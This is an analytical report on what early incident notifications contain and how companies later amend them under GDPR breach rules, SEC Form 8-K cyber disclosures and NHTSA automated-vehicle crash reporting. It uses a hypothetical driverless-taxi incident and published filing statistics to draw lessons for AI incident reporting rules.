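# What Early Incident Notifications Contain: Evidence from Cyber and Vehicle Filings, and What It Means for AI Reporting Rules

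## What a first incident report is and where the evidence comes from

An incident notification is a report that a company must file by law after something goes wrong, such as a theft of personal data, an attack on its computers or a crash of one of its vehicles. Many of these laws, including newer ones on AI incidents, set a deadline of days. Few investigations finish that quickly, so companies report in stages. The first report is the earliest notification that the law requires after an incident, whatever that law calls it. A follow-up report is any later filing that completes, corrects or withdraws the first report. The trigger is the event from which the deadline is counted, such as learning of the incident or deciding that it is serious.

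A first report is mainly meant to alert someone outside the company that there is something to look into. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports on automated vehicles. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), an NHTSA notice that replies to public comments, calls this scheme an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. The agency wants reports soon after a crash, while the evidence is fresh, so it asks for alleged crashes as well as verified ones. NHTSA rejected some commenters' request for independent verification of the reports because checking would delay the information and the agency can investigate for itself when a report looks serious.

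Financial trade associations are more critical of early reporting. They have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to rescind its cyber incident rule, which requires listed companies to tell investors about serious attacks. According to LexBlog's summary, they argue that the rule leads to premature disclosure and leaves investors with less useful information. The disagreement stems partly from who reads the reports, since a regulator can ask the company for more detail, while an investor has to decide whether to sell based on a thin report.

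The first report also starts a record that later updates add to. NHTSA gives every crash report an ID, and each update keeps that ID but gets a new version number, according to the agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Readers can therefore follow how a company's account changed.

### The three filing systems

In the European Union, *Art. 33 GDPR* (GDPR.eu), part of the General Data Protection Regulation, sets the rules for reporting breaches of personal data to the authorities. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify its data-protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 33(4), a controller that cannot supply all the required information at once may supply it in stages. It must also keep a record of every breach so that the authority can check what it did. The article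 does not provide for publication, and outsiders mostly know these reports through what the authorities later disclose.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of those authorities, has drafted a common form. In EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), the filer marks a notification as complete or incomplete. Marking it incomplete lets the filer give answers such as "to be determined" for the number of people affected. An unknown field is one that the filer leaves blank or answers in this way. EDPB (2026) announced that the draft would be open for consultation until 5 August 2026, with a timeline to follow. The draft shows where European practice is heading, but the existing evidence comes from older forms.

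US listed companies report major events to the SEC on Form 8-K and amend those reports on Form 8-K/A. Since December 2023 they have had to report material cyber incidents under a separate heading, Item 1.05. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably want to know it. Companies may also voluntarily report other events under Item 8.01. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the first year by the law firm Debevoise, describes how SEC staff steered companies towards Item 8.01 for incidents that the companies had not found to be material. It counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05.

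Companies file the crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. The order applies only to the companies it names (106 in May 2026) and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 advanced driver assistance system (Level 2 ADAS) steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible.

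NHTSA receives unredacted crash reports but publishes them with redactions. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The first two are narrow, but the narrative is the free-text account of the crash, so redacting it can remove the most informative part of the report.

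| | EU data breach | US cyber incident | US automated-vehicle crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | The controller | A US listed company | A manufacturer or operator named in the order |
| Who reads | The data-protection authority | Investors, SEC staff, anyone else | NHTSA, then the public |
| What is public | Nothing, under Article 33 itself | The whole filing | A monthly data file with redactions |
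| What the form asks | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, countermeasures, a contact | Nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its actual or reasonably likely impact | Vehicle, system engaged, road and scene, damage, worst injury alleged, narrative |
| Trigger | Awareness of the breach | A finding that the incident is material | Notice of the crash, verified or not |
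| Deadline | 72 hours | Four business days | Five calendar days for serious crashes |
| Duty to update | Supply the rest "without undue further delay" | File an 8-K/A within four business days of getting required information that was missing | File an update by the 15th of the next month if there is materially new information in any of nine fields |

### Three clocks and one incident

Going by length alone, the three deadlines look much alike. The triggers set them apart.

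NHTSA's reporting clock starts the earliest of the three, when a company receives alleged facts that would meet the reporting criteria, even if it doesn't believe them. The source can be anything, including a press report or a lawsuit. The company then has five days to report (one day for some crashes under earlier versions of the order) if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For ADS vehicles, the five-day deadline also covers crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

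The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and a controller that takes longer must give reasons. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package in *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Parliament had yet to agree its own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

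The SEC's clock starts last, when the company decides that the incident is material. The rule, as quoted by JD Supra, requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but how long it investigates first is partly up to the company. Under a narrow national-security exemption, the US Attorney General can secure a delay of up to 120 days.

A hypothetical incident shows how much this matters. A company listed in New York runs driverless taxis in Phoenix and Munich. In mid-May 2026, an intruder gets into its booking system unnoticed. On Monday 1 June, one of the Phoenix taxis hits a parked van while driving itself, and the taxi's air bags deploy. The taxi sends an alert within minutes. At 10:00 on Tuesday 2 June, engineers reviewing the logs find traces of the intruder and see that someone has copied the customer file, which includes German customers. On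 Thursday 11 June, with bookings falling, the managers conclude that the theft is material.

The data-breach notification is due first, at 10:00 on Friday 5 June. After three days, the company can probably name the kinds of data in the file and give a rough number of customers, but it may not know how the intruder got in.

The crash report is due on Saturday 6 June. NHTSA moves its other deadlines to the next business day when they fall on a weekend, but not this one. After five days the company has good data on speed and position, but it may not know whether the passenger was hurt or whether the intruder had anything to do with the crash.

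The Form 8-K is due on Wednesday 17 June, four business days after the finding and fifteen calendar days after the engineers discovered the theft. The company therefore has five times as long to prepare its report to investors as it had for its report to the data-protection authority. None of the deadlines is counted from mid-May, when the intrusion began.

The deadlines for follow-up reports are spread out further. If the company hears on 9 June that the passenger went to hospital, the "highest severity alleged" field changes and the update is due by 15 July. If the Form 8-K left the financial impact open and the company can put a figure on it on Monday 22 June, the amendment is due by Friday 26 June. The rest of the data-breach information has no fixed deadline, but the company must provide it without undue delay.

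Real companies have mostly filed faster than the invented one, which took eleven business days from detection. Debevoise found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and filing under Item 1.05, and a mean of 7.88. Nearly half filed within four business days. The SEC's trigger allows a long investigation before filing, but many filers in the first year did not take that time.

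If a manufacturer's privately owned Level 2 cars transmit little data, it may learn of a crash only when the owner complains or sues, perhaps a year later. The five-day reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the crash, so a report filed a year afterward can still be on time.

### Four faults

A first report can have four kinds of fault. The following sections cover them separately because they have different causes and need different remedies.

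Early reports usually lack some facts, and the rules allow for this. NHTSA explains on its data page that a company may learn from a vehicle's telemetry that an air bag deployed, but not whether the passengers wore seat belts or anyone was injured. Its order requires companies to file what they have by the deadline and give a reason for each item they cannot answer.

A first report can get facts wrong. In January 2021 the bank Flagstar disclosed a cyberattack in a Form 8-K and wrote that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. Flagstar amended the filing two weeks later, and in 2024 it settled with the SEC for $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Errors can also be innocent. One company in the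 Debevoise review first blamed a nation-state for an attack and later amended its filing to name a cybercrime group, perhaps only because it had learned more.

Placeholder figures belong under the same heading. A placeholder figure is a number that the filer enters to meet a deadline or a threshold, without meaning it as an estimate. It looks like any other number, so a reader can mistake it for a count.

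A statement can also be so vague that it commits the company to almost nothing. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, wrote in December 2023 that "the full scope, nature and impact of the incident are not yet known", which would be true of nearly any attack in its first week. This is close to a declared missing fact, but the SEC's staff also asked for details the company might already have been able to give, such as which business operations the attack had affected and what material effects were already known. In its January 2024 amendment, V.F. said more about the scope but reported no further material impacts.

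Whether a report is late depends on the event that triggers the deadline. A crash report filed a year after the crash may be on time, while a data-breach notification filed on the fourth day is late and needs an explanation. The EDPB's draft form checks this automatically, showing a field for the reasons for delay if more than 72 hours have passed since the time the filer entered for becoming aware of the breach. Lateness under Item 1.05 can't be calculated this way, because much depends on whether the company took unreasonably long to reach its finding.

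Penalties do not always depend on these distinctions. Under NHTSA's order, failing to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" carries the same civil penalty, up to $27,874 per violation per day. But the distinctions matter for designing forms and deadlines. A few more days would let companies fill in some missing facts, but would not have corrected Flagstar's first filing if, as the SEC found, the bank already had the right information when it filed.

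### What the filings can and cannot show

Public filings are good evidence of how often companies revise their reports. Debevoise found that 13 of the 26 companies had amended their cyber filings. Based on the reports it has received, NHTSA expects companies to update 9 percent of their five-day reports on Level 2 ADAS crashes and 4 percent of those on ADS crashes.

These figures are not error rates, because a company can amend a report that was entirely true. Many of the SEC amendments added things that happened or came to light after the first filing, such as repairs or further moves by the attacker. A low figure doesn't prove that the first reports were accurate, either. ADS vehicles' many sensors record a lot, which is a good reason to expect fuller first reports. But NHTSA requires an update only when new information reaches the company, and the company has no duty to look for it.

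The filing record doesn't show errors that nobody corrects. If a company undercounts the customers affected and never recounts, the record contains one filing and no amendment, just as it would if the first number had been right. Someone outside the company may still find the error by checking. NHTSA, for example, has found that companies reporting under earlier versions of its order sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, and it is working with them on corrections. Such cases show that some first reports are wrong, but not how many other errors remain undetected.

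The three collections also differ in what they leave out. Item 1.05 filings cover incidents that companies judged material, plus some that companies reported there in the rule's early months without judging them material. NHTSA warns that its crash data are not statistically representative. A manufacturer with good telemetry learns of more crashes and so reports more, and companies do not have to supply the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. The agency also publishes only the month and year of each date, so outsiders cannot use the dates to check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

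## Reading a European data-breach notification

Outsiders rarely see a European breach notification, so they have to rely on the law that lists its contents, the forms authorities use, the guidance on filling them in, and the totals some authorities publish. These sources show fairly well what a first report contains, but they give much less information about how often one is incomplete or wrong.

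### What Article 33(3) requires

Article 33(3) of the GDPR requires a breach notification to include at least four items. The controller must describe the nature of the breach, including, where possible, the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. It must also name someone the authority can contact, describe the likely consequences, and state what it has done or proposes to do about the breach.

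How much of this a controller knows depends partly on when its 72 hours begin. They begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) means having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first spend a short time finding out whether there was a breach, and that time does not count. A controller that detects its own breach therefore already knows when the 72 hours begin that something has happened to personal data, and it usually knows where.

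A controller whose data sit with a contractor, which the GDPR calls a processor, may know far less. The EDPB treats the controller as aware of a breach once the processor has told it, and the processor need not assess the risk first. So the 72 hours can begin with a short email about a system that the controller cannot inspect. Many controllers are probably in this position. Marie-Laure Denis, who chairs the French data-protection authority (CNIL), says in its *Annual report* for 2025 that breaches often involve service providers.

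The contact is the easiest item to fill in. The nature of the breach is harder, because one incident can combine several types. In a confidentiality breach, someone sees or obtains data without permission. In an integrity breach, someone alters data, and in an availability breach, the controller loses data or cannot reach them. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays. Staff soon notice that they can't open their files, so the controller can report the loss of availability at once. Someone has to go through the logs to find out whether the attackers also copied the files, which may take much longer than three days. The EDPB lists cyber incidents among the breaches that may need this kind of forensic work.

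A controller can usually identify the categories of people and data involved once it knows which system the breach affected, since it should know what it keeps there. The EDPB wants the first report to mention any category that points to a particular harm, such as passport numbers, which could be used for identity theft. The number of people affected takes longer to establish. A controller can often count the rows in a database on the first day, but that gives only the maximum number of people whose data could have been taken. The EDPB accepts approximations and says the lack of a precise figure should not delay the notification.

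A controller can make a sensible forecast of the likely consequences from the categories alone, though the forecast may change if it turns out that the data were encrypted, or that the attacker also took the key. The controller knows what countermeasures it has already taken, but it can't plan a lasting repair until it knows the cause.

The notification that the invented taxi company of the previous section must file by Friday 5 June might look like this.

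| Required item | What the company can write by Friday | What waits for forensic work |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the breach | Someone outside the company copied the customer file | How and when the intruder got in, and whether they altered anything |
| Categories | Customers; their names, contact details and trips | Whether the intruder opened other files, such as payment records |
| Numbers | About 140,000 people, from the rows in the file | Duplicate entries, and people listed in any other file |
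| Contact | The data protection officer's name and telephone number | Nothing |
| Likely consequences | Fraudulent emails, and exposure of where people travel | Whether customers also face payment fraud |
| Measures | Staff passwords reset, booking system offline | Permanent repairs, which depend on how the intruder got in |

This division comes from the guidance and the forms, not from counts of the fields that real filers left open.

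A misdirected email would leave far less in the right-hand column, because the sender can look up which file went out, how many people it listed and who received it. According to the software vendor Beyond Encryption (2024), misdirected email was the most common type of incident reported in the UK in the first quarter of 2024, with 539 reports. In France, half of the 6,167 notifications that CNIL received in 2025 concerned hacking. An authority that receives mostly reports of misdirected emails should get more complete first reports than one that receives mostly reports of hacking, even if the companies in both countries are equally careful. Any comparison of completeness between countries would have to allow for differences in the types of incident reported.

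### Reporting in phases

The EDPB calls phased notification under Article 33(4) "a safe way to meet the notification obligations" when a controller knows that a breach has occurred but does not yet know its extent. The controller should say in its first report that information is missing and more will follow, and give reasons for the delay. The authority should then agree with the controller on how and when to send the rest, though the controller can send relevant new details at any time.

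EU rules for telecoms providers allowed phased notification before the GDPR did, according to the EDPB. Some forms have also set a deadline for the follow-up report, such as CNIL's *Notification de violation de données à caractère personnel* (2019), which called for an initial notification within 24 hours and the supplement no more than three days later. The GDPR sets no such deadline, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a follow-up is late.

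The duty to notify under Article 33 depends on the risk to people, and a full assessment of that risk can easily take longer than 72 hours. The law firm Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* quotes a separate set of EDPB guidelines, with worked examples, that allows controllers to notify while they are still assessing the risk and send the results afterwards. Some controllers will therefore report breaches that they later find they did not have to report. The EDPB accepts this, and says in its main guidelines that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

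Two of the EDPB's examples concern a lost USB key, and together they show how a valid first report can later be cancelled. In the first, a controller loses a key holding unencrypted personal data. It often can't find out whether anyone has read the data, but it knows the key is gone. That loss is an availability breach, so the controller became aware of a breach when it realised the key was missing. In the second, a controller notifies the authority within 72 hours that it has lost a key holding customer data, then finds the key misfiled on its own premises. It updates the authority and asks it to amend the notification.

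The first report in that case described people as affected even though their data had never left the building. The report was still correct given what the controller knew at the time, and waiting for a full search would have been worse if a stranger had the key. A count that treats every withdrawn notification as an error would wrongly include this one.

Phasing covers only information that the controller does not have yet. The Irish authority has fined Meta over a notification that left out information the company could have included. Phasing also does not postpone any duty to warn the people concerned. If there is an immediate threat of identity theft, the EDPB expects the controller to tell them without undue delay, and in exceptional cases even before it tells the authority.

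### Marking a report complete, incomplete or withdrawn

Notification formats have varied between member states (National Law Review, 2026). The French format already separates first reports from later ones. CNIL's *Violation de données personnelles* (2023), a sheet for preparing a notification, lists three types: complete, initial, and supplementary or amended. A supplementary notification must cite the number, date and time of the initial one. Filers can tick a box if they do not yet know which kinds of data or people the breach involves, but the sheet has only a space for the approximate number of people. A filer with no idea of the number must leave the space empty or improvise an entry, which invites placeholder figures.

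EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft common form, deals with this better. The filer states whether the notification is new or a follow-up and whether it is complete. In a follow-up, the filer can also withdraw the earlier notification by entering its ID and a reason. The form's two example reasons are a duplicate notification and a breach that an initial assessment found to carry no risk. Because these reasons are so different, readers would not learn much from a count of withdrawals unless the authority also sorted them by reason.

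Thirteen questions reserve a provisional answer, such as "to be determined" or "under assessment", for incomplete notifications. They concern:

- when the breach happened and what caused it
- whether data got out, and whether outsiders could read them
- the categories and numbers of people and records
- the likely consequences and the level of risk
- whether the controller will inform the people affected

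The questions that offer a provisional answer are a fair guide to what the authorities think a controller may not know after three days. The authorities evidently expect every filer to know when the controller became aware of the breach, how it discovered the breach, and whether the breach was one of confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the form has no provisional answer for those questions.

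The form also separates facts the filer does not know yet from facts it will never know. For the number of people, the choices are an exact number, an approximate number, "number cannot be determined" and "number to be determined". The authority can expect a follow-up report if the filer chooses the last of these, but not if the filer chooses "number cannot be determined". On the French sheet, an empty space could mean either. A controller that lost a USB key but had a backup could give the exact number of people and still answer "not possible to assess" on whether anyone had read their data.

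Parts of the draft are unclear or inconsistent. The question on how severe the impact could be also offers "to be determined", but doesn't limit that answer to incomplete notifications. Unless the authorities add the limit, a filer could mark a notification as complete without having determined the severity. The two questions on records are also slightly inconsistent. According to the explanatory note to one, a bare "500" could mean 5 types of data about 100 people or 100 types about 5 people, so filers should specify which they mean. The note to the next defines the number of records as the number of single entries in the database. Two careful filers could therefore report different totals for the same breach.

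A filer also has no way to mark a number as a maximum. The taxi company would probably enter its 140,000 as an approximate number, and the authority could not tell from that whether the true figure was likely to be slightly higher or much lower.

Authorities can't yet rely on any of this, because the Board adopted the draft on 8 June 2026 for consultation only. EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026), the Board's consultation page, gives no date for authorities to start using the form. The Board intends authorities to build the form into an online tool that would show filers only the questions that apply to them. The form may eventually become compulsory. The EU's Digital Omnibus, the package that would also extend the deadline to 96 hours, would have the Board draft a common template for the Commission to adopt, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopt draft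 data breach notification template* (2026).

### What the published figures show

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same 72-hour deadline. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes a large dataset of the breach reports it receives. In its notes to the data, ICO (2024) explains that the entries generally reflect what an organisation said when it first reported. Case handlers use later information to decide the outcome of a case but do not add it to this system. The dataset is therefore useful for studying what organisations say at first, but not for measuring how often they change it.

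The ICO's data do not show what share of reports were preliminary. Its *Glossary of terms* defines nine items, from the type of incident to the hours taken to report, and none of them indicates whether a report was preliminary or withdrawn. In France, filers mark their notifications as initial or complete, so CNIL could calculate the share, but its headline total for 2025 does not separate the two. Anyone who wants to look further could start with CNIL's notification dataset on data.gouv.fr.

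The share of reports with an unknown number of people affected is just as hard to find. The ICO leaves missing details out of its dashboard, so a chart of people affected covers only the cases with a reported number. UK organisations have less reason to answer "unknown", because the ICO's glossary advises them to give the maximum number that may be affected, or their total number of customers if all of them could be.

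Suppose a retailer has 200,000 customers and an intruder copies the records of 20,000. If the retailer follows the advice, it reports 200,000, and the dataset keeps a figure ten times too high. The retailer means this figure as an upper limit, so it isn't quite a placeholder, but it will mislead anyone who reads it without that explanation, just as a placeholder would.

The ICO has warned against reading the figures as counts. In a December 2024 response to a freedom-of-information request, it wrote that the totals depend on what organisations say when they first discover and report an incident (ICO, 2024). The number they give is often an estimate and sometimes the maximum. It may also have been unknown or miscalculated then, and the true figure can be higher or lower.

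The Record, a cybersecurity news site, nevertheless used the dataset to report a total: ransomware attacks in one year compromised data on potentially more than 5.3 million people from over 700 UK organisations. Organisations that reported their maximum estimate of people affected inflate this total. But it also omits cases that the ICO moves to a separate system, which may include some of the larger and more serious ones. The dataset alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

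On the Isle of Man, which is outside both the UK and the EU, the Information Commissioner gave a similar warning about a quarterly total. Manx Radio's *Over 800 people affected in Q1 2025/26 as reporting nearly doubles* reported that the figure could rise because several cases were still under investigation. Its later story, *Data breach impact rises sharply as cyber incidents affect thousands*, still gave 800 for that quarter. The investigations may have found hardly anyone else, or nobody may have updated the figure.

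There are more figures on filing times, but they vary widely. Organisations reported 42 percent of incidents after the 72-hour deadline in 2023-4, according to Beyond Encryption's reading of the ICO data. On the Isle of Man, organisations met the deadline for 92 percent of breaches in one quarter and 82 percent in the quarter before, but those quarters had only 39 and 52 reports.

The British figure is probably too high because of the way the ICO records times. Its system requires a time of discovery as well as a date, and if the organisation gives only the date, the case handler enters midnight. An organisation that discovers a breach at 17:00 on Monday and reports it at 16:00 on Thursday has taken 71 hours. If the case handler enters midnight at the start of Monday, the system shows 88 hours and labels the report late. This error can only affect reports made more than 48 hours after discovery.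 The ICO does not say how many of those lacked a time, so the 42 percent is best read as an upper limit.

The 72 hours for filing a notification don't include the time an organisation takes to detect the breach. *RGPD la santé représente 12 % des violations de données personnelles*, an article in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, gives detection times in its report on CNIL's review of the GDPR's first five years. Organisations noticed half of all breaches within 10 hours, but the average was 113 days because a minority went unnoticed for a very long time. When detection is that slow, some of the logs may no longer exist by the time the 72 hours begin.

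The closest figure to a withdrawal rate comes from Guernsey, also outside the EU. In ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026), the island's data-protection authority found that 10 of the 49 breach reports from April to June did not meet the threshold for a reportable breach. That share, about one in five, is high, and it fits the EDPB's advice to report first and finish the assessment later. However, the figure covers only one quarter on a small island, and it reflects the authority's decisions rather than withdrawals by filers. The authority did not complain about these reports and praised organisations for being proactive.

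Counting notifications is also an unreliable way to count incidents. CNIL received more than 17,000 notifications in five years, but Le Quotidien du Médecin cautions that this isn't the number of incidents, because a single hack can lead many organisations to notify. Conversely, the EDPB lets a controller report several similar breaches in one "bundled" notification if they involve the same type of data, breached in the same way over a short period. One attack on a large service provider could therefore greatly change a rate calculated per notification if the provider's customers all filed the same incomplete report.

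The authorities are also unlikely to catch many errors themselves. The ICO opened investigations into only 3 percent of breach reports in 2024-25, down from 6 percent, according to *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25* (Erdos, 2025). In the other 97 percent, a wrong figure is likely to stay wrong unless the organisation corrects it. Health data call for similar caution because health and care bodies typically notify the ICO before a full investigation, according to a note in *Notified Incidents Reports 2024* (2025), the NHS's list of incidents they reported.

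These figures don't show what share of first reports were incomplete, or what share the filer later completed. They also don't show whether European first reports are more or less reliable than the American cyber filings, half of which the companies amended in the rule's first year. Nor do they show whether early counts of people tend to be too high or too low, or whether one more day would produce fuller reports. The effect of an extra day depends on how many of the missing facts turn up on the fourth day and how many take a month. An authority could find out by comparing the dates of first and follow-up reports for the same breach, question by question. The EDPB's form would make that fairly simple, since each follow-up carries the ID of the notification it completes.

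## Reading a US company's first cyber filing and its amendments

The SEC publishes each Form 8-K and its amendments on EDGAR, its public database of filings, so anyone can compare a company's first report with its follow-ups. Outsiders can't do this with European breach notifications. The right filings are hard to find because companies can report a cyber incident under more than one heading, and five months after the rule took effect, the SEC's staff changed which heading many of them use.

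### What Item 1.05 requires

Under Item 1.05, as quoted in PLI's *A Cybersecurity Incident Form 8-K*, a company need only describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material impact the incident has had or is reasonably likely to have. The company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

Under Item 1.05, the company writes a few paragraphs rather than filling in fields like those on the European forms. The rule doesn't specifically require the number of people affected. If a fact is missing, the company either states that it doesn't know it yet or doesn't mention it.

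An instruction attached to the item requires the company to amend its filing within four business days of getting missing information. Gerding (2024) quotes the instruction in a footnote to *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*. The first report must state that the information is missing, and the company must determine it without unreasonable delay.

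This duty covers only what Item 1.05 requires. A company that restores its last few servers does not have to tell investors unless that changes something material. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company met the deadline, because it runs from an event inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a law firm's review, found that companies do not say in their amendments when they learned the new information.

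First reports have a similar gap. edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial catalogue, lists 71 filings under Item 1.05 from December 2023 to 15 June 2026, including amendments. By its count, only 12 give the date on which the company found the incident material, and in nine of those the company met the four-day deadline. For the rest, a reader can usually work out how long after detection the company filed, but not whether it filed on time.

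### How uncertain cases moved to Item 8.01

In the rule's first five months, many companies filed under Item 1.05 while stating that they had not yet decided whether the incident was material, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024). Some may have feared that the SEC would later second-guess a decision to wait. But because of these filings, investors could not assume that a company reporting under Item 1.05's heading, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", thought its incident was material.

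In a statement on 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to use a heading other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01, for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet assessed. If a company later decides that such an incident is material, it should file again under Item 1.05.

Gerding also said that a company should file under Item 1.05 from the start when an incident is so serious that the company knows it is material before knowing its impact. The first filing should tell investors what they need to know about the incident's nature, scope and timing, and state that the company has not yet determined the impact. The company should amend the filing later.

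The statement has no legal force, but companies quickly changed how they reported. Debevoise counted 17 companies that reported under Item 1.05 before the statement and nine from then to the end of 2024. Under Item 8.01, it counted six in 2024 before the statement and 28 after. The combined rate stayed at about five companies a month, which suggests that the statement mostly moved reports from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 and had little effect on the overall rate.

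Suppose the invented taxi company wants to tell investors about the stolen customer file on Friday 5 June, when it notifies the data-protection authority, but its managers have not yet decided whether the theft is material. It files under Item 8.01. On 11 June the managers decide that the theft is material, and on 17 June the company files under Item 1.05. The second filing follows up on the first but is not an amendment, so someone counting amendments would miss it, and someone counting only Item 1.05 filings would mistake it for the company's first report.

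### What the first reports contained

Seven of the 26 companies in the Debevoise review identified a material impact in their first filing under Item 1.05. Two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 had not identified one by February 2025, although Item 1.05 is the heading for material incidents.

The staff's statement also seems to have changed how often companies identified a material impact in their first filing. Two of the 17 companies that filed before the statement did so, compared with five of the nine that filed after it. These are small numbers, but one would expect this change if companies that were unsure whether their incidents were material had started using Item 8.01.

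Descriptions of the data usually came later. Twenty companies reported that someone had accessed or taken data. Six of them described the stolen or targeted data in the first report, nine did so only in an amendment, and five did neither. Customers could therefore have used the first report to judge whether to worry about identity theft in fewer than a third of these cases.

Companies could say more about disruption to their operations, which 65 percent reported at some stage. Debevoise points out that disruption is easier to identify early than financial or reputational harm. It also found that 14 companies caused some of the disruption themselves while dealing with the attack. Finding out what the intruder copied takes longer, as it does with European notifications.

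Reviewers disagree somewhat about how good these reports are. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies report quickly but provide only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig found that later filings said more about the affected systems and data than those from the first half of 2024. Both could be right, because the early filings had so little detail that later ones could improve and still be sparse. Many of these reports were also written in the first week of an investigation, since the median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days.

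### How many companies file again

Half of the companies in the Debevoise review amended their filings, but other counts give lower shares. The counts cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

| | Debevoise | Block | edgar.tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last date covered | February 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| Filings under Item 1.05 | Not stated | 54 | 71 |
| Companies | 26 | 36 | 49 |
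| Companies that filed again | 13 amended | 15 filed more than once | 19 amended |
| Share of companies | 50% | 42% | 39% |

The amendment figures in the last column count the entries that edgar.tools marks as amendments, 22 in all. The catalogue's headline gives 48 companies, but its entries contain 49 names. The entries up to February 2025 cover 26 companies, 13 of which had amended their filings, the same figures as in the Debevoise review.

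Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied how share prices moved after these filings. Of the 36 companies in the sample, 21 filed once, 12 filed twice and three filed three times. Block counts each filing as a separate incident, so a company that filed three times appears to have had three incidents.

That is almost certainly wrong, because edgar.tools lists one original filing and two amendments for each of the three companies (Key Tronic, UnitedHealth and First American). It marks the later filings as amendments for every company that had filed more than once by Block's end date, except the electronics company Data I/O. Block's 15 of 36 is therefore a good estimate of how many companies filed follow-up reports, but not of how many had repeated incidents.

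The mistake also affects the study's main result. Block found that share prices fell by 3.07 percent on average between the day before a filing and five trading days after it. That average mixes first reports with amendments, including some in which the company said it had recovered, so it doesn't measure how investors react to a first report alone.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini counted 55 incidents in 80 filings, with about a third of the companies filing more than once. Its total almost certainly includes filings under other headings, because even by June 2026 only 49 companies had used Item 1.05. A lower share of repeat filers makes sense in such a sample, since the duty to supply missing information applies to Item 1.05 filings and a company that files under Item 8.01 may never have to add anything.

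The share of companies that amend also seems to have fallen since the first year, when about half did. In the edgar.tools catalogue, 10 of the 17 companies that first filed under Item 1.05 before the staff's statement later amended, compared with 9 of the 32 that first filed after it. A few of the later companies had little time to amend before the catalogue ends, but too few to explain the difference. More likely, companies with the most open questions now file first under Item 8.01.

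The median gap between the first report and the first amendment was just under four weeks for the 18 companies that filed both under Item 1.05, based on the catalogue's dates. First American filed its first amendment after seven days, while the drug distributor Cencora and the technology company Wytec each took about five months.

### What companies add, and what they correct

According to Debevoise, companies have used amendments to report details of the incident and its impact, as well as repairs and further actions by the attacker. Greenberg Traurig found that companies mostly used amendments to announce that operations had resumed and that they had found no material impact.

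Greenberg Traurig knew of no company that had confirmed a material impact in an amendment, but Debevoise counted two that first identified one there. Debevoise is probably right, because it describes one of these cases in some detail. The company first reported the incident under Item 8.01, then said in an Item 1.05 filing that a material impact was reasonably likely, and later confirmed in an amendment that the incident had materially affected its business and results.

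Several companies first reported an intrusion, then reported a data theft in an amendment. edgar.tools, which uses software to label each filing by type of incident, labels the first reports from Prudential, MarineMax, Key Tronic and Nucor "unauthorized access" and their first amendments "data breach". The labels are rough (First American's label changes to "data breach" and then back), but the pattern is consistent with Debevoise's finding that companies often describe the stolen data only in an amendment.

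An amendment can add to the first report by answering questions it left open, or correct something it got wrong. It is a correction if it shows that a sentence in the first report was false when the company wrote it. Otherwise, it only adds information. For example, if a company first writes that it can't ship orders and a month later writes that it has caught up, the later statement is an addition because both can be true.

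By this test, clear corrections are rare in the published reviews. The Debevoise review doesn't count corrections separately, and its only likely example is the company that changed its account of who had attacked it. The SEC says Flagstar's amendment also replaced a false statement, but the bank filed that amendment before Item 1.05 existed.

The small number of corrections is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because many first reports contain little that could turn out to be wrong. If a company writes that it is still investigating the scope of an incident, no later discovery will contradict that statement. A company that gives a number in its first week is more likely to have to correct it, even if its report is more useful.

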